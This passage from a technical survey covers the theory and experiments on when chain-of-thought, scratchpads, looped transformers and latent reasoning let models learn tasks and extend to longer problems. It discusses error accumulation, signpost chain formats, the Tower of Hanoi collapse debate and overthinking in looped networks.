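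Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that such labels are enough to learn every yes-or-no problem in P. As in Li and colleagues' construction, the text gives the value of each gate in a polynomial-size circuit, one gate at a time. A simple recurrent network, if wide enough, learns to predict all the gates from a polynomial number of examples and training updates. The bound on the training needed grows exponentially with the number of earlier tokens a step depends on, but it stays polynomial here because each gate has only a few inputs.

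After this training with teacher forcing, the network has to use its own earlier values. Wies and colleagues show that the final answer's error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of 100 steps is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 10 percent of the time.

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) gives a similar result for an even simpler model, which chooses each token by comparing weighted sums of the earlier tokens. Without written steps, this model cannot compute even the parity of two bits, but by writing *T* tokens it can compute anything that a circuit of *T* threshold gates can, and it can efficiently learn to do so.

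Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a model needs for a task its length complexity. Shorter chains can make learning harder. For the parity of a hidden subset of *n* bits, combining *k* bits per step shortens the chain to about *n*/*k* tokens, but the computation that gradient-based methods need to learn each step grows exponentially with *k*. Labels on easy problems therefore have to include steps small enough to learn, even if the model has enough layers to skip some of them.

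Malach also trained a network without attention to multiply two four-digit numbers by writing out every step of the calculation. It was right on 96.9 percent of new pairs, compared with 5.3 percent for GPT-4. All the numbers had four digits, so the experiment does not test transfer to longer ones. Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on written steps, but it still failed on larger products.

### One rule for every step

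Malach's proof allows a different rule at each position in the chain, so a chain of *T* tokens requires learning *T* rules. A transformer instead uses the same weights for every token. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) shows that sharing one rule can make the number of examples needed independent of the chain's length.

Suppose the learner has to choose among *N* possible rules. Each rule leads to exactly one answer for each question, however many steps it takes, so there are at most *N* ways of mapping questions to answers. A learner that picks any rule consistent with its data has an error rate of at most *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, after

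(2/*ε*) × (ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*))

examples. If 1,000 bits are enough to describe any of the rules, and *ε* and *δ* are both 1 percent, this comes to about 140,000 examples for chains of ten steps or ten thousand.

This bound holds even if the learner sees only final answers, so those answers can contain enough information to identify a good rule. But finding that rule may take far too much computation.

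Rules with real-valued weights form an infinite set, so Joshi and colleagues also measure a set of rules by its VC dimension *D*, the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of outputs. With written steps, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to *D* log *T*. With answers alone, it can grow in proportion to *DT*. For *D* = 100 and *T* = 1,000, that is about 1,000 examples with written steps and 100,000 with answers alone, ignoring constant factors.

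The difference comes from how much of the rule's behaviour the learner can see. If tokens are 0 or 1, the learner sees from *m* written chains which token the rule adds to each of *mT* known texts. Rules of dimension *D* can behave in at most about (*mT*/*D*)^*D* ways on that many texts, and the logarithm of this number grows only with log *T*. When the steps are hidden, each question could have up to 2^*T* different continuations, and the logarithm grows with *T* itself. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) examines whether longer chains are harder to learn when the steps are visible, and counts a chain as wrong if it contains any wrong token.

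Written steps also make learning computationally easier, because every token becomes an ordinary labelled example. If the rule compares a weighted sum of recent tokens with a threshold, linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time. Joshi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can learn these rules from answers alone if threshold circuits of some constant depth are hard to learn. That hardness follows from common cryptographic assumptions. Such circuits are in TC0, so the difficulty does not come from a need for serial depth.

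They also construct a set of rules that can carry out any program. With written steps, the number of examples needed to learn a program depends mainly on the program's length, not on how long it runs. The program for following cups applies the next swap to the last row, and it is the same length for three swaps as for three thousand.

All these guarantees apply to new questions from the same distribution as the training questions, with chains of the same length. Transfer to harder problems also requires the easy ones to cover every case a step may involve. With five cups, there are 120 possible rows and 10 possible swaps, so the update rule has 1,200 cases. In a chain of three swaps that starts from A B C D E, only 46 rows can come before a swap, so such chains cover at most 460 cases. Chains of five swaps can cover all 1,200, because any row is at most four swaps from the start. Longer chains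 then contain no new updates, although the model still has to find the right swap in a longer list.

### The globality barrier

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose globality degree as a measure of which tasks transformers can learn without reasoning steps. A task's globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs in the input, give some information about the answer. This information may shrink as the input length *n* grows, but no faster than some power of 1/*n*.

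Abbe and colleagues' main example is deciding whether a list of links forms one ring of 2*n* nodes or two rings of *n* nodes. Fewer than *n* links cannot close a ring in either case, so a learner looking at a small part of the list has no clue to the answer. The globality degree therefore grows with *n*. They conjecture that transformers trained from random weights cannot efficiently learn to do even slightly better than chance on such tasks, and they support this with experiments and proofs under additional assumptions.

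This barrier to learning is different from the limit on depth. The parity of a whole string has a globality degree of zero, because the number of 1s determines it. Transformers still have trouble learning it on long strings, so a low degree does not guarantee that they will learn a task in practice.

Abbe and colleagues compare three kinds of scratchpad, which is another name for the space where a model writes its chain of thought:

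- An agnostic scratchpad gives the model room to write but has no labels for what it writes. It does not overcome the barrier.
- An educated scratchpad comes with labels for intermediate steps. It overcomes the barrier if each step has a low globality degree. For the rings, the model can start at one node and write down one neighbour after another, using a single link each time.
- An inductive scratchpad also restricts what the model reads, so that each new state depends only on the question and the previous state. The model then learns one update that it can repeat. On some arithmetic tasks, this let models handle inputs up to six times as long as those in training.

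A chain that lists the order of the cups after each swap has the structure of an inductive scratchpad. A model trained on labels for an educated scratchpad may also learn to use earlier parts of the chain that happen to be informative on short problems, and this habit can fail on longer ones.

### Rewarding only the final answer

The result on agnostic scratchpads leaves open what rewards can do for a model that already writes some useful steps. He et al. studied this case with four-layer networks and sequences of 32 elements of A5. They first trained the networks to write the running products, stopping after 3,000 training steps, while accuracy was still well below 1. They then used reinforcement learning for another 1,500 steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

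After training with three different reinforcement-learning algorithms, the networks had accuracies between 0.709 and 0.804. When He and colleagues replaced the written products with text that carried no information about them, accuracy fell to between 0.014 and 0.019, about the same as guessing. The networks therefore still depended on their chains. But the experiment does not show that rewards can lead networks to discover steps, because supervised training had already taught these networks which steps to write.

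He and colleagues had first tried starting from networks that were always right. Every attempt then earned the same reward, so training did not favor any attempt over another, and the networks did not change.

A network that has not learned to write products guesses the right answer once in 60 attempts, but those successes are unrelated to what it wrote. Even a fairly good chain earns little extra reward on a long sequence. If each step is right 90 percent of the time and errors are independent, a 32-step chain is error-free only 3 percent of the time, about twice the rate of lucky guesses. A four-step chain is error-free 66 percent of the time.

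Easy problems make it much clearer which chains are worth repeating. But if the model can solve them in one pass, writing steps earns no extra reward. Rewards can therefore teach a model to write steps only on problems that it often fails in one pass but sometimes solves with a correct chain. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* studies a one-layer transformer that has to follow a path through a graph. It proves that rewards for final answers lead the transformer to a step-by-step method if enough of the training problems require few steps. Without such problems, learning becomes infeasible. As a model improves, the problems that can teach it to write steps get longer, so the training problems may have to get longer too.

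A rise in accuracy during reinforcement learning is weak evidence that a large pretrained model has learned to reason from correct rewards, because the ability may already come from pretraining. He et al. trained Qwen3-8B-Base with random rewards that did not depend on the answer. Its accuracy on competition mathematics was 62 percent after 30 training steps, 70 percent after 150 and 64 percent after 300.

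### What a one-pass grader can check

Hard problems have no labels, so another model may have to grade the solutions. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. If it does this in one forward pass, it has the same depth limit as a model that answers without a chain of thought.

Despite this limit, a one-pass grader can check a complete record of the cups. Each row has to follow from the previous row and one swap, so the grader can check all the rows in parallel and combine the results with an AND gate. He and colleagues point out that a shallow computation can check a chain like this whenever each step follows easily from the question and a bounded number of earlier steps. The grader can therefore check a chain of 3,000 swaps that it could not have worked out itself.

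Each check must be very reliable, though. If a check wrongly rejects a correct row 0.1 percent of the time, and these errors are independent, the grader rejects about 95 percent of correct 3,000-row chains.

A solution that omits the intermediate rows is harder to grade. If TC0 differs from NC1, no one-pass grader can check a bare final order at every length, because copies of it could test all 120 orders in parallel and so find the correct one. He et al. conclude that any shallow verifier of a bare conclusion would also be a shallow solver, but this holds only when there are few possible answers. For example, a shallow circuit can check a proposed factorization of a large number by multiplying the factors, but trying all possible factors would take far too many copies of the circuit.

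A grader may still be able to check a chain with smaller gaps. The four-layer networks that He and colleagues trained without a chain tracked about 30 products in A5, so a grader of similar depth might check a chain that skips a few products at a time. If the gaps were too large, the grader would have to write out the missing steps before giving a grade, and it would no longer be a one-pass grader.

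## Whether reasoning learned on short chains extends to long ones

A model that has learned how a swap changes a row of five cups can do any single step of a 3,000-swap chain. To complete the whole chain correctly, it must have a very low error rate per step and keep finding the right swap and the right row as the text gets longer.

### How errors accumulate

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets all *T* steps right with probability *p*^*T*. At 99 percent per step, about 37 percent of 100-step chains contain no errors.

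| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A chain ten times as long therefore needs an error rate ten times lower to succeed equally often.

Whether one error ruins the answer depends on the task. With the cups, an error is permanent unless a later error undoes it, because the same swap applied to two different rows always gives two different rows. When the task is to track a robot in a corridor, walls can correct an error. The gap between the written position and the true one shrinks whenever a wall stops one but not the other, and once the gap is zero the chain is correct again.

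Self-correction lowers the error rate. Suppose a model rereads each new row and fixes 90 percent of its errors without adding new ones. Its error rate per step falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and it completes 90 percent of 100-step chains instead of 37 percent. The model can then write about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success, but that chance still falls exponentially with length.

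Rereading also helps only if the second attempt is likely to be right when the first was wrong. A model that picks the wrong swap because the list has become too long will probably pick the wrong one again. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to solve a puzzle, it often settled on an early wrong answer and wasted the rest of its tokens.

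### Attention in longer problems

Huang and colleagues' proof that chains can carry over to longer problems depends on how attention finds the inputs to each step. In their problems, every state has a name. The clause *x*3 = *g*3(*x*2) means that applying the change *g*3 to the state *x*2 gives *x*3. To write the value of *x*3, the model must find this clause and the value it wrote for *x*2. The feed-forward network then applies the change. This last step works the same way at any length, but the lookup gets harder because a longer problem contains more irrelevant clauses.

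At the last step of an *L*-step problem, the text contains 2*L* clauses, and only two of them are relevant. Suppose that after training on two-step problems, the two irrelevant clauses receive 1 percent of the attention. If every irrelevant clause keeps the same weight relative to the relevant ones, the 198 irrelevant clauses in a 100-step problem receive half of the attention. If training had reduced the irrelevant share in two-step problems to 0.01 percent, the share in a 100-step problem would be only about 1 percent.

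With a dial, only one change is right at each step, so attending to the wrong clause usually gives a wrong answer, and training keeps focusing attention more on the right clause. Huang and colleagues prove that training on one- and two-step problems is then enough to solve problems of up to about *d*^*c* steps, where *d* is the vocabulary size and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

When the model tracks a single cup among five, about a fifth of the wrong clauses would also give the right answer, so training error can become very small while attention remains spread out. For this case, Huang and colleagues guarantee only that the reasoning extends to chains twice as long as those in training.

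A model can use that doubling to train itself. It writes chains for problems twice as long as those it trained on, trains on these chains, and doubles the length again. Huang and colleagues prove that the model reaches the longest problems the vocabulary allows after about log *d* rounds, with no further labels from people. The method works because nearly all the chains the model writes at double the length are correct. A real model without this guaranteed accuracy could train on its own mistakes.

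In their experiments, one-layer transformers trained on five-step chains and had to continue from their own earlier steps at test time. On a task with a six-position dial, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 160 steps. On the five-object task, accuracy fell at much shorter lengths, but after self-training at 10, 20 and 40 steps it was also nearly perfect up to 160.

What the model writes down may matter as much as the group. If it wrote out the full row of cups at each step, the chain would have the same advantage as the dial, because exactly one rearrangement leads from any full row to any other. Huang and colleagues did not test this.

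### A limit for chains with a fixed vocabulary

A result in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. They prove that, with a finite vocabulary and standard position encodings, chains that extend to arbitrary lengths in their learning model can solve only problems in TC0. If TC0 differs from NC1, such chains cannot track five cups as they are swapped, even though a transformer with a chain can express the solution.

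In their idealized learning model, the learner receives every correct chain up to some length and selects a transformer that fits them all, favoring simple ones whose operations depend on relative rather than absolute position. Earlier work showed that this learner succeeds on longer inputs if C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, can express the task. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition and compare two counts. It cannot search for the position whose count equals a given number. Such a search is one way to find the 500th swap in a list where the same ten swaps keep recurring.

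Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for chains of thought does perform this search, by comparing vectors that encode the counts. But the vectors for neighbouring numbers are almost identical. For 100 and 101, the dot product is about five billionths below that of a perfect match. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, point out that softmax attention would need larger and larger weights to separate such scores as the context grows. A learner biased towards simple weights therefore does not find this solution.

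Kraus and colleagues prove that, for a problem outside TC0, the learner keeps failing when test length grows with training length at some rate. That rate could be much faster than doubling, so the theorem does not rule out moderate extrapolation. It also does not describe gradient descent.

The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues let the vocabulary grow with problem length. Every state in a problem has a different name, so a problem with more steps needs more names. The model finds the next change by matching names, without counting positions. With a fixed vocabulary, names would have to repeat in long problems, and a match would no longer identify a single step. The short training problems draw their names at random from the whole vocabulary, so training covers every name even though it includes no long problems.

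### Signposts and value changes

Kraus and colleagues prove that a growing vocabulary removes the limit for their idealized learner too. The learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length if the chain is written in a suitable format. The chain's length is at most proportional to the number of steps the machine takes plus the length of its input.

The format marks places in the input with unique tokens called signposts. A model can find a place again by looking for the same signpost, however far back it is. Finding the latest value there is a separate problem, because the place may appear many times in the chain. Kraus and colleagues therefore record each change together with the old value.

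In the chain of eight swaps from earlier, the first position holds A, then B, then A again, and finally E. A list of these values only gives the answer to a reader who can tell which entry came last. A list of changes gives it through counting alone:

| Cup | There at the start | Changes to this cup | Changes from this cup | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 (B→A) | 2 (A→B, A→E) | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 (A→B) | 1 (B→A) | 0 |
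| E | 0 | 1 (A→E) | 0 | 1 |

The cup with a balance of 1 is now in the first position. The order of the entries makes no difference, so a C-RASP program with signposts can find that cup at any length.

Parity is in TC0 and does not need signposts, but the format of the chain still matters. The usual chain has one entry per bit, so the model has to find the next bit at each step. In the value-change format, the model starts with "even" and adds an entry for each 1 in the input, alternating between "odd" and "even". For 1101 it writes even, odd, even, odd. To know when to stop, it only has to compare the number of entries with the number of 1s.

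Kraus and colleagues tested these formats on six-layer transformers trained on lengths up to 30 and tested up to 60. On parity, the value-change format worked up to twice the training length, while the usual chain failed. On the task with five swapped objects, signposts worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes improved the results further. Signposts also helped on Boolean formulas.

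In a simpler version with only two kinds of object, signposts greatly reduced the number of chains in which the model's first error was copying the wrong swap. On longer chains, most of the remaining first errors were wrong updates, which stayed rare with value changes.

These results are closer to a best case than a typical one, because Kraus and colleagues reported the best three runs for each format, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer problems. When they trained on lengths up to 50, only one run on the five-object task generalized to longer sequences. In the Boolean task, the added markers also indicate which operands each operator takes, so some of the benefit may come from easier parsing.

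The training also requires choosing a maximum length in advance. The signposts in each short example start at a random number, so that the model learns all the signposts it will need at test time. Kraus and colleagues note that half as many signposts as the context window has tokens would be enough.

Signposts helped pretrained models without further training. Kraus and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 70 billion weights, giving them five worked examples in the prompt and using ordinary numbers as the signposts. Accuracy generally rose on problems involving formulas and swapped objects, and it rose more on longer problems.

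### When written proofs do worse than direct answers

A model may fail to finish a long chain even with a good format. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned language models to decide whether statements in propositional logic are true. Some models learned to write a full proof first, and others to answer directly. They trained the models on statements with proofs of up to median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

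Writing proofs helped on two sets of highly varied statements with fairly short proofs, but answering directly worked better on two narrower sets. On the set with the longest proofs, a 7-billion-parameter model was up to 50 percentage points more accurate answering directly.

That set is based on the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole holds at least two pigeons. Its proofs can be exponentially long, but in the basic version the answer depends only on whether there are more pigeons than holes. Tong and colleagues used a version that is harder because each pigeon can use only some of the holes. Direct answers also did better on the other narrow set, which only requires checking whether a given statement occurs in a list.

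Tong and colleagues measure depth by the number of states a fixed search procedure visits, including dead ends. This number can be far larger than the number of dependent steps the answer requires. Their results therefore show that a long chain can be a poor choice when a shorter method exists, but not that a single pass can replace a chain on a task with high serial depth.

Many failures on long proofs happened because the model never stopped writing and so never gave an answer. The models that wrote proofs did generally make fewer mistakes about whether a statement was true.

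In a simpler setting, Tong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to decide whether one symbol leads to another along a line of links. Some models answered directly, while others first wrote a trace listing every symbol on the line. Doubling the width of the vectors doubled the length of line that a direct model could learn, but multiplied it by only about 1.4 for a model with a trace. Tong and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the longer text, which makes the relevant symbol harder to pick out. On tasks with many separate lines, the model with a trace generalized to longer distances much better than the direct model.

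### Replacing old steps with a summary

If long text is the problem, a model can discard steps it no longer needs. Brösamle and Eckstein trained transformers to solve Sudoku by imitating a search program that tries a number, continues, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. After every 512 tokens of work, the model writes a summary of the search and continues from that summary alone.

A 12-layer model trained on puzzles whose full chains had at most 4,096 tokens solved 99.96 percent of 10,000 randomly chosen test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which take 1 to 9 million tokens each, at least 240 times as many as any chain in training. If every wrong token ruined the solution, solving 92 percent of these hardest puzzles would require fewer than about one error in ten million tokens.

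Models that kept their whole chain in view failed on puzzles that needed much longer chains than those in training. Six-layer versions trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens did poorly even on chains much shorter than that, although six layers were enough for models that used summaries. Adding two layers fixed the problem within the trained range, but storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 made almost no difference.

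Summaries avoid the problem of long chains because the model never has to read more text than it did in training. A hard Sudoku needs a longer search than an easy one but has the same 81 cells, so the summary does not grow. Brösamle and Eckstein acknowledge that the result depends on the summary not growing. If a prompt listed 3,000 swaps, each summary would also have to repeat the remaining swaps, so the first summaries would be far longer than any from training on short lists.

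### The dispute over puzzle collapse

Shojaee and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that the reasoning models they tested had not developed general problem-solving skills for planning. They gave models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, four kinds of puzzle whose size could be adjusted. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond some size accuracy fell to zero on every kind.

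One of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2^*n* − 1 moves. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical model that writes ten tokens per move and has a 99.5 percent chance of getting each move right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no error |
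|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 53% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically 0 |

Claude and DeepSeek could write at most 64,000 tokens. Under these assumptions, that was too few to list the solution for 13 disks, however well they reasoned, so their failures at that size are evidence only about the output limit.

The limit does not explain failures on smaller puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues found that near the point of collapse, models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of tokens left. But a sudden collapse can happen without a sudden loss of skill. In the table, the same accuracy per move gives mostly correct solutions for 7 disks and almost none for 10. Errors on individual moves could also explain why models did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm, since having the algorithm does not prevent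 mistakes in carrying it out. Such errors do not explain why the models wrote less.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a test in which models wrote a short program to print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, instead of listing its 32,767 moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, and it measures a different skill from listing the moves. The program is a common textbook example, so a model could reproduce it from memory and still fail to carry out the moves itself.

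The reply also objects to measuring difficulty by the number of moves. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas a puzzle with a much shorter solution may require searching through many options. This would explain why models can make more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but fail on shorter planning problems. The reply also points out that some river-crossing puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross with a boat that holds three, so a model would be marked wrong on any puzzle of that size, whatever it wrote.

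The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of serial depth, because a move's number in the sequence determines the move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and the two zeros at the end mean that it moves the third-smallest disk. A similar calculation gives the pegs. A circuit could therefore compute all the moves in parallel, with constant depth. A long solution tests whether a model can produce many moves without an error, which is a different ability from carrying out many dependent steps.

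The sizes at which these models collapsed do not show where later models would fail. To find out why a model collapses, researchers could give it a position from the middle of a long solution and ask only for the next move. If accuracy per move stays the same in puzzles with more disks, the collapse comes from accumulated errors or the output limit. If accuracy falls, the model has not learned a rule that works at every size.

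## Loops, latent states, filler tokens and repeated sampling

Writing out steps is one way to use more computation on a hard problem at test time. A network can also run its layers again, pass vectors instead of words from one step to the next, insert blank tokens before it answers, or produce many answers and vote. Some of these methods lengthen the chain of dependent operations, while others only add operations that run in parallel. A method can take a model with a fixed number of layers beyond TC0 only if it lengthens the chain by an amount that grows with the size of the problem.

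### Mazes and overthinking

A looped network applies the same block of layers repeatedly, using each output as the next input. Every repetition has the same weights, so the network can run more loops at test time than in training. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained looped networks on 50,000 9×9 mazes and tested them on 13×13 mazes. An answer counted as correct only if it marked the shortest path exactly.

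Networks trained with 20 loops, or 84 layers, solved about half of the larger mazes. With 5 more loops at test time, they solved more than 70 percent. Ordinary networks, which have separate weights in each layer, cannot gain depth at test time by looping. They also did worse at equal depth, solving 22.5 percent of the larger mazes with 44 layers, compared with 29.7 percent for looped networks.

The researchers also trained networks to compute the running parities of 32-bit strings. With extra loops, these networks solved more than 90 percent of longer test strings. Their outputs settled in order from the first bit to the last, as in a step-by-step method.

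Parity is in TC0, so computing it does not require more depth for longer strings. These networks needed more depth because each convolutional layer updates a position using only its close neighbours. With filters three positions wide, information moves one position per layer. The experiments therefore show that a network can learn a process that solves longer strings when repeated more times, but not that this process is the shallowest possible.

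Running such a network for too long can ruin its answer. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this overthinking and propose two remedies:

- Recall gives the block a fresh copy of the problem at every loop. Without it, the block sees only its own last output, so any detail of the maze that it loses is gone for good.
- Progressive loss trains the network to continue from a partial solution. The network runs for a random number of loops, and training then rewards it for reaching the answer after a further random number. It cannot learn behaviour that works only at, say, the thirtieth loop.

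Networks with both remedies, trained with at most 30 loops, went much further than the earlier ones.

| Task | Size in training | Size in testing | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running parities | 32 bits | 512 bits | 97% |
| Mazes | 9×9 | 59×59 | 97% |
| Mazes | 9×9 | 201×201 | 74% |

Without recall, the networks failed on the 59×59 mazes. With recall but without progressive loss, they solved 83 percent of them. The test on the largest mazes included only 100 mazes. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464. One 201×201 maze took 2,000 loops, equivalent to about 10,000 layers.

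These networks avoid overthinking because they settle on the solution and stay there. When Bansal and colleagues replaced a network's vectors after 50 loops with those from a different maze, the network returned to the solution of its original maze. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why this requires recall. Without recall, the block is the same function for every problem, so the states in which it can settle are also the same, and the problem only determines which one it reaches. Recall allows the states themselves to change with the problem.

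The gains were smaller on chess puzzles. After training on the 600,000 easiest puzzles, recall and progressive loss raised accuracy on the next 100,000 by about 4 percent. Every chess board is the same size, and a puzzle that is hard for people may require a different idea rather than more repetitions of the same step.

### Looped transformers

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) tested whether looping can replace separate layers in a transformer. It compared a single layer used once, a single layer looped several times, and an ordinary network with a separate layer for each loop.

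| Task | One layer | One layer, looped | Separate layers, same depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100% |
| Following 32 hops in a sequence | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% |
| Generated school mathematics | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% |

On these tasks, depth mattered much more than the number of weights. Looping hurt performance more in language models trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped models were worse at predicting text and recalling facts than ordinary models of the same depth, but came close to them on reasoning tasks. All of these networks used the same number of loops in testing as in training, so the comparison does not show transfer to harder problems.

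Saunshi and colleagues also prove that a looped transformer can simulate *T* steps of a chain of thought with *T* loops. Tasks whose parts can be combined in pairs need only about log *n* loops. In both cases, the number of loops has to grow with the problem, and a model that always loops 12 times is equivalent to a deeper network of fixed depth.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested transfer directly with questions about invented facts that the model must answer without writing steps. They trained a looped four-layer block on questions with up to 12 hops. The models struggled on longer questions when run with no more loops than in training. When run with more, a model trained with 6 loops reached 14 hops, and one trained with 8 reached 19.

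Looping also helped in a way that extra depth does not explain. Some facts appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a two-hop question. An ordinary eight-layer transformer could not learn to combine these facts, however long it trained, but a four-layer block looped twice could. The ordinary network may store a fact only in its early layers, where the second hop cannot use it, while the looped network has the same facts available in every loop.

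### Why more loops eventually hurt

The models in the multi-hop experiments also showed overthinking, as their confidence in the right answer rose with additional loops and then fell. Varying the number of loops at random during training slowed the decline. Recall, which feeds the question back in at every loop, did not stop it, so recall is not a general remedy for overthinking.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, explain the decline mathematically for a simplified transformer that decides which nodes of a graph are connected. After *t* loops, the network holds the matrix

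*H*(*t*) = *E* + *γ*^((3^*t* − 1)/2) × (*P*^(3^*t*) − *E*).

*P* spreads information one step along the links, so *P*^(3^*t*) spreads it 3^*t* steps. Every entry of the matrix *E* is the same, as if every node were equally connected to every other. Training sets the number *γ*.

If *γ* were exactly 1, extra loops would only spread information further. But the spreading is not quite complete at the end of training, and a *γ* slightly below 1 reduces the resulting error. Extra loops then compound this bias. If the second term has a weight of 99 percent after three loops, for example, its weight falls to 75 percent after six and 8 percent after eight, when nodes with no path between them look connected.

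The number of loops therefore has to fall within a range. A network trained with three loops on paths of 4 nodes correctly identified every connection in two separate paths of 16 nodes after six loops. With fewer loops it missed connections, and with more it reported connections that didn't exist. Training with more loops brings *γ* closer to 1 and widens the range. The proof covers a transformer without softmax or feed-forward layers, so it illustrates one cause of overthinking and may not describe every case.

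*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) reports a different cause in transformers trained to follow up to 11 relations. The intermediate result stayed readable in the network's vectors, but the network could no longer use it. In one network, a simple readout still identified an earlier intermediate result 97 percent of the time, while the network's score for applying the next relation to it had fallen from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding a fixed vector to the state holding that result raised the score back to 0.70.

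### What looped transformers learn to do

A looped transformer could track five cups by combining moves in pairs, which would take only a few more loops each time the sequence doubled. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, found that their trained networks used a slower method, in which each loop extended the correct running products by a fixed number of positions. A network that had learned S5 (the permutations of five items) with one loop per element got 13 percent of the products in a 32-element sequence right after 4 loops, 51 percent after 16 and 99 percent after 32.

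Networks trained with fewer loops advanced further per loop, but only as far as training required, so doubling a sequence's length still doubles the number of loops needed. The method does supply depth that grows with the input. Of 22 networks trained from scratch on A5 with one loop per element, 8 learned to chain the moves and generalized to longer sequences. On S5, training failed until the networks had mastered products of two elements. After that, all 10 runs solved at least 92 percent of sequences twice as long as those in training.

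Zhang and colleagues also trained looped transformers on the 32-bit parity benchmark from the maze experiments. Two of the four runs solved nearly all 128-bit strings, but no run solved any 256-bit strings. The convolutional networks had reached 512 bits. With attention, a position can pick up interference from anywhere in a long string, while convolution shields it from distant parts of the input.

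A network can succeed on longer inputs without carrying out more steps. One task used by Liang and colleagues starts with a number *s* and repeatedly replaces it with the remainder of *s* × *x* + 1 after division by *M*, where each step has its own multiplier *x*. With *M* = 50, a step with multiplier 10 followed by one with multiplier 5 always gives 6, whatever *s* was before. The answer then depends only on later multipliers, so a long sequence may be no harder than a short one.

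When *M* is prime, a nonzero multiplier never erases the earlier state in this way. One type of looped transformer generalized to longer sequences for every composite *M* tested but for only one of the three primes. On some of the tasks with composite *M*, the correct intermediate values were also hard to find in the network's vectors.

There is less evidence about large pretrained models. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues introduced Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion weights, which improves when it runs more loops at test time. Zhang and colleagues report that studies of its internal vectors found limited signs of a hidden chain of thought. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that repeating layers of ordinary pretrained models, without retraining, raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points on several benchmarks. The gains were largest on multiple-choice questions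 that depend heavily on knowledge, so they are weak evidence that the models carried out longer calculations.

### Continuous thoughts and recurrent layers

A model can also carry out a chain of thought without writing words. In Coconut ("chain of continuous thought", 2024), the model uses the vector from its last layer as the next input instead of choosing a token. Each vector takes one pass through the model, so it adds as much serial depth as a written token.

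A continuous thought can hold thousands of times as many bits as a token, but it passes small errors on to the next step. Choosing a token removes these errors, because slightly different vectors usually lead to the same choice.

Some chains of latent thoughts are shallow. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) distinguishes methods that generate latent thoughts one after another from methods that refine a fixed set of them together. Refinement adds one pass of depth per round, so a hundred thoughts refined together in five rounds add five passes, while a hundred generated in order add a hundred. If the number of rounds is fixed, the procedure is a shallow circuit, and the result by He and colleagues on constant-pass pipelines applies.

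A looped transformer can also build up depth from one token to the next. Normally, each loop reads the vectors that earlier tokens had at the same loop. If the first loop at a new token instead reads the previous token's vectors from its last loop, the chain of sequential computation grows with the length of the text, even though the number of loops per token is fixed.

Recurrent layers likewise carry a state from token to token, but Mamba stays in TC0 because it only rescales each number in its state. Unlike cup swaps, rescalings have the same combined effect in any order. Layers that multiply the state by a full matrix can track the cups, since a 5×5 matrix can swap two of five entries. Combining the matrices in pairs gives a chain of dependent operations whose length grows with log *n*.

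### Filler tokens

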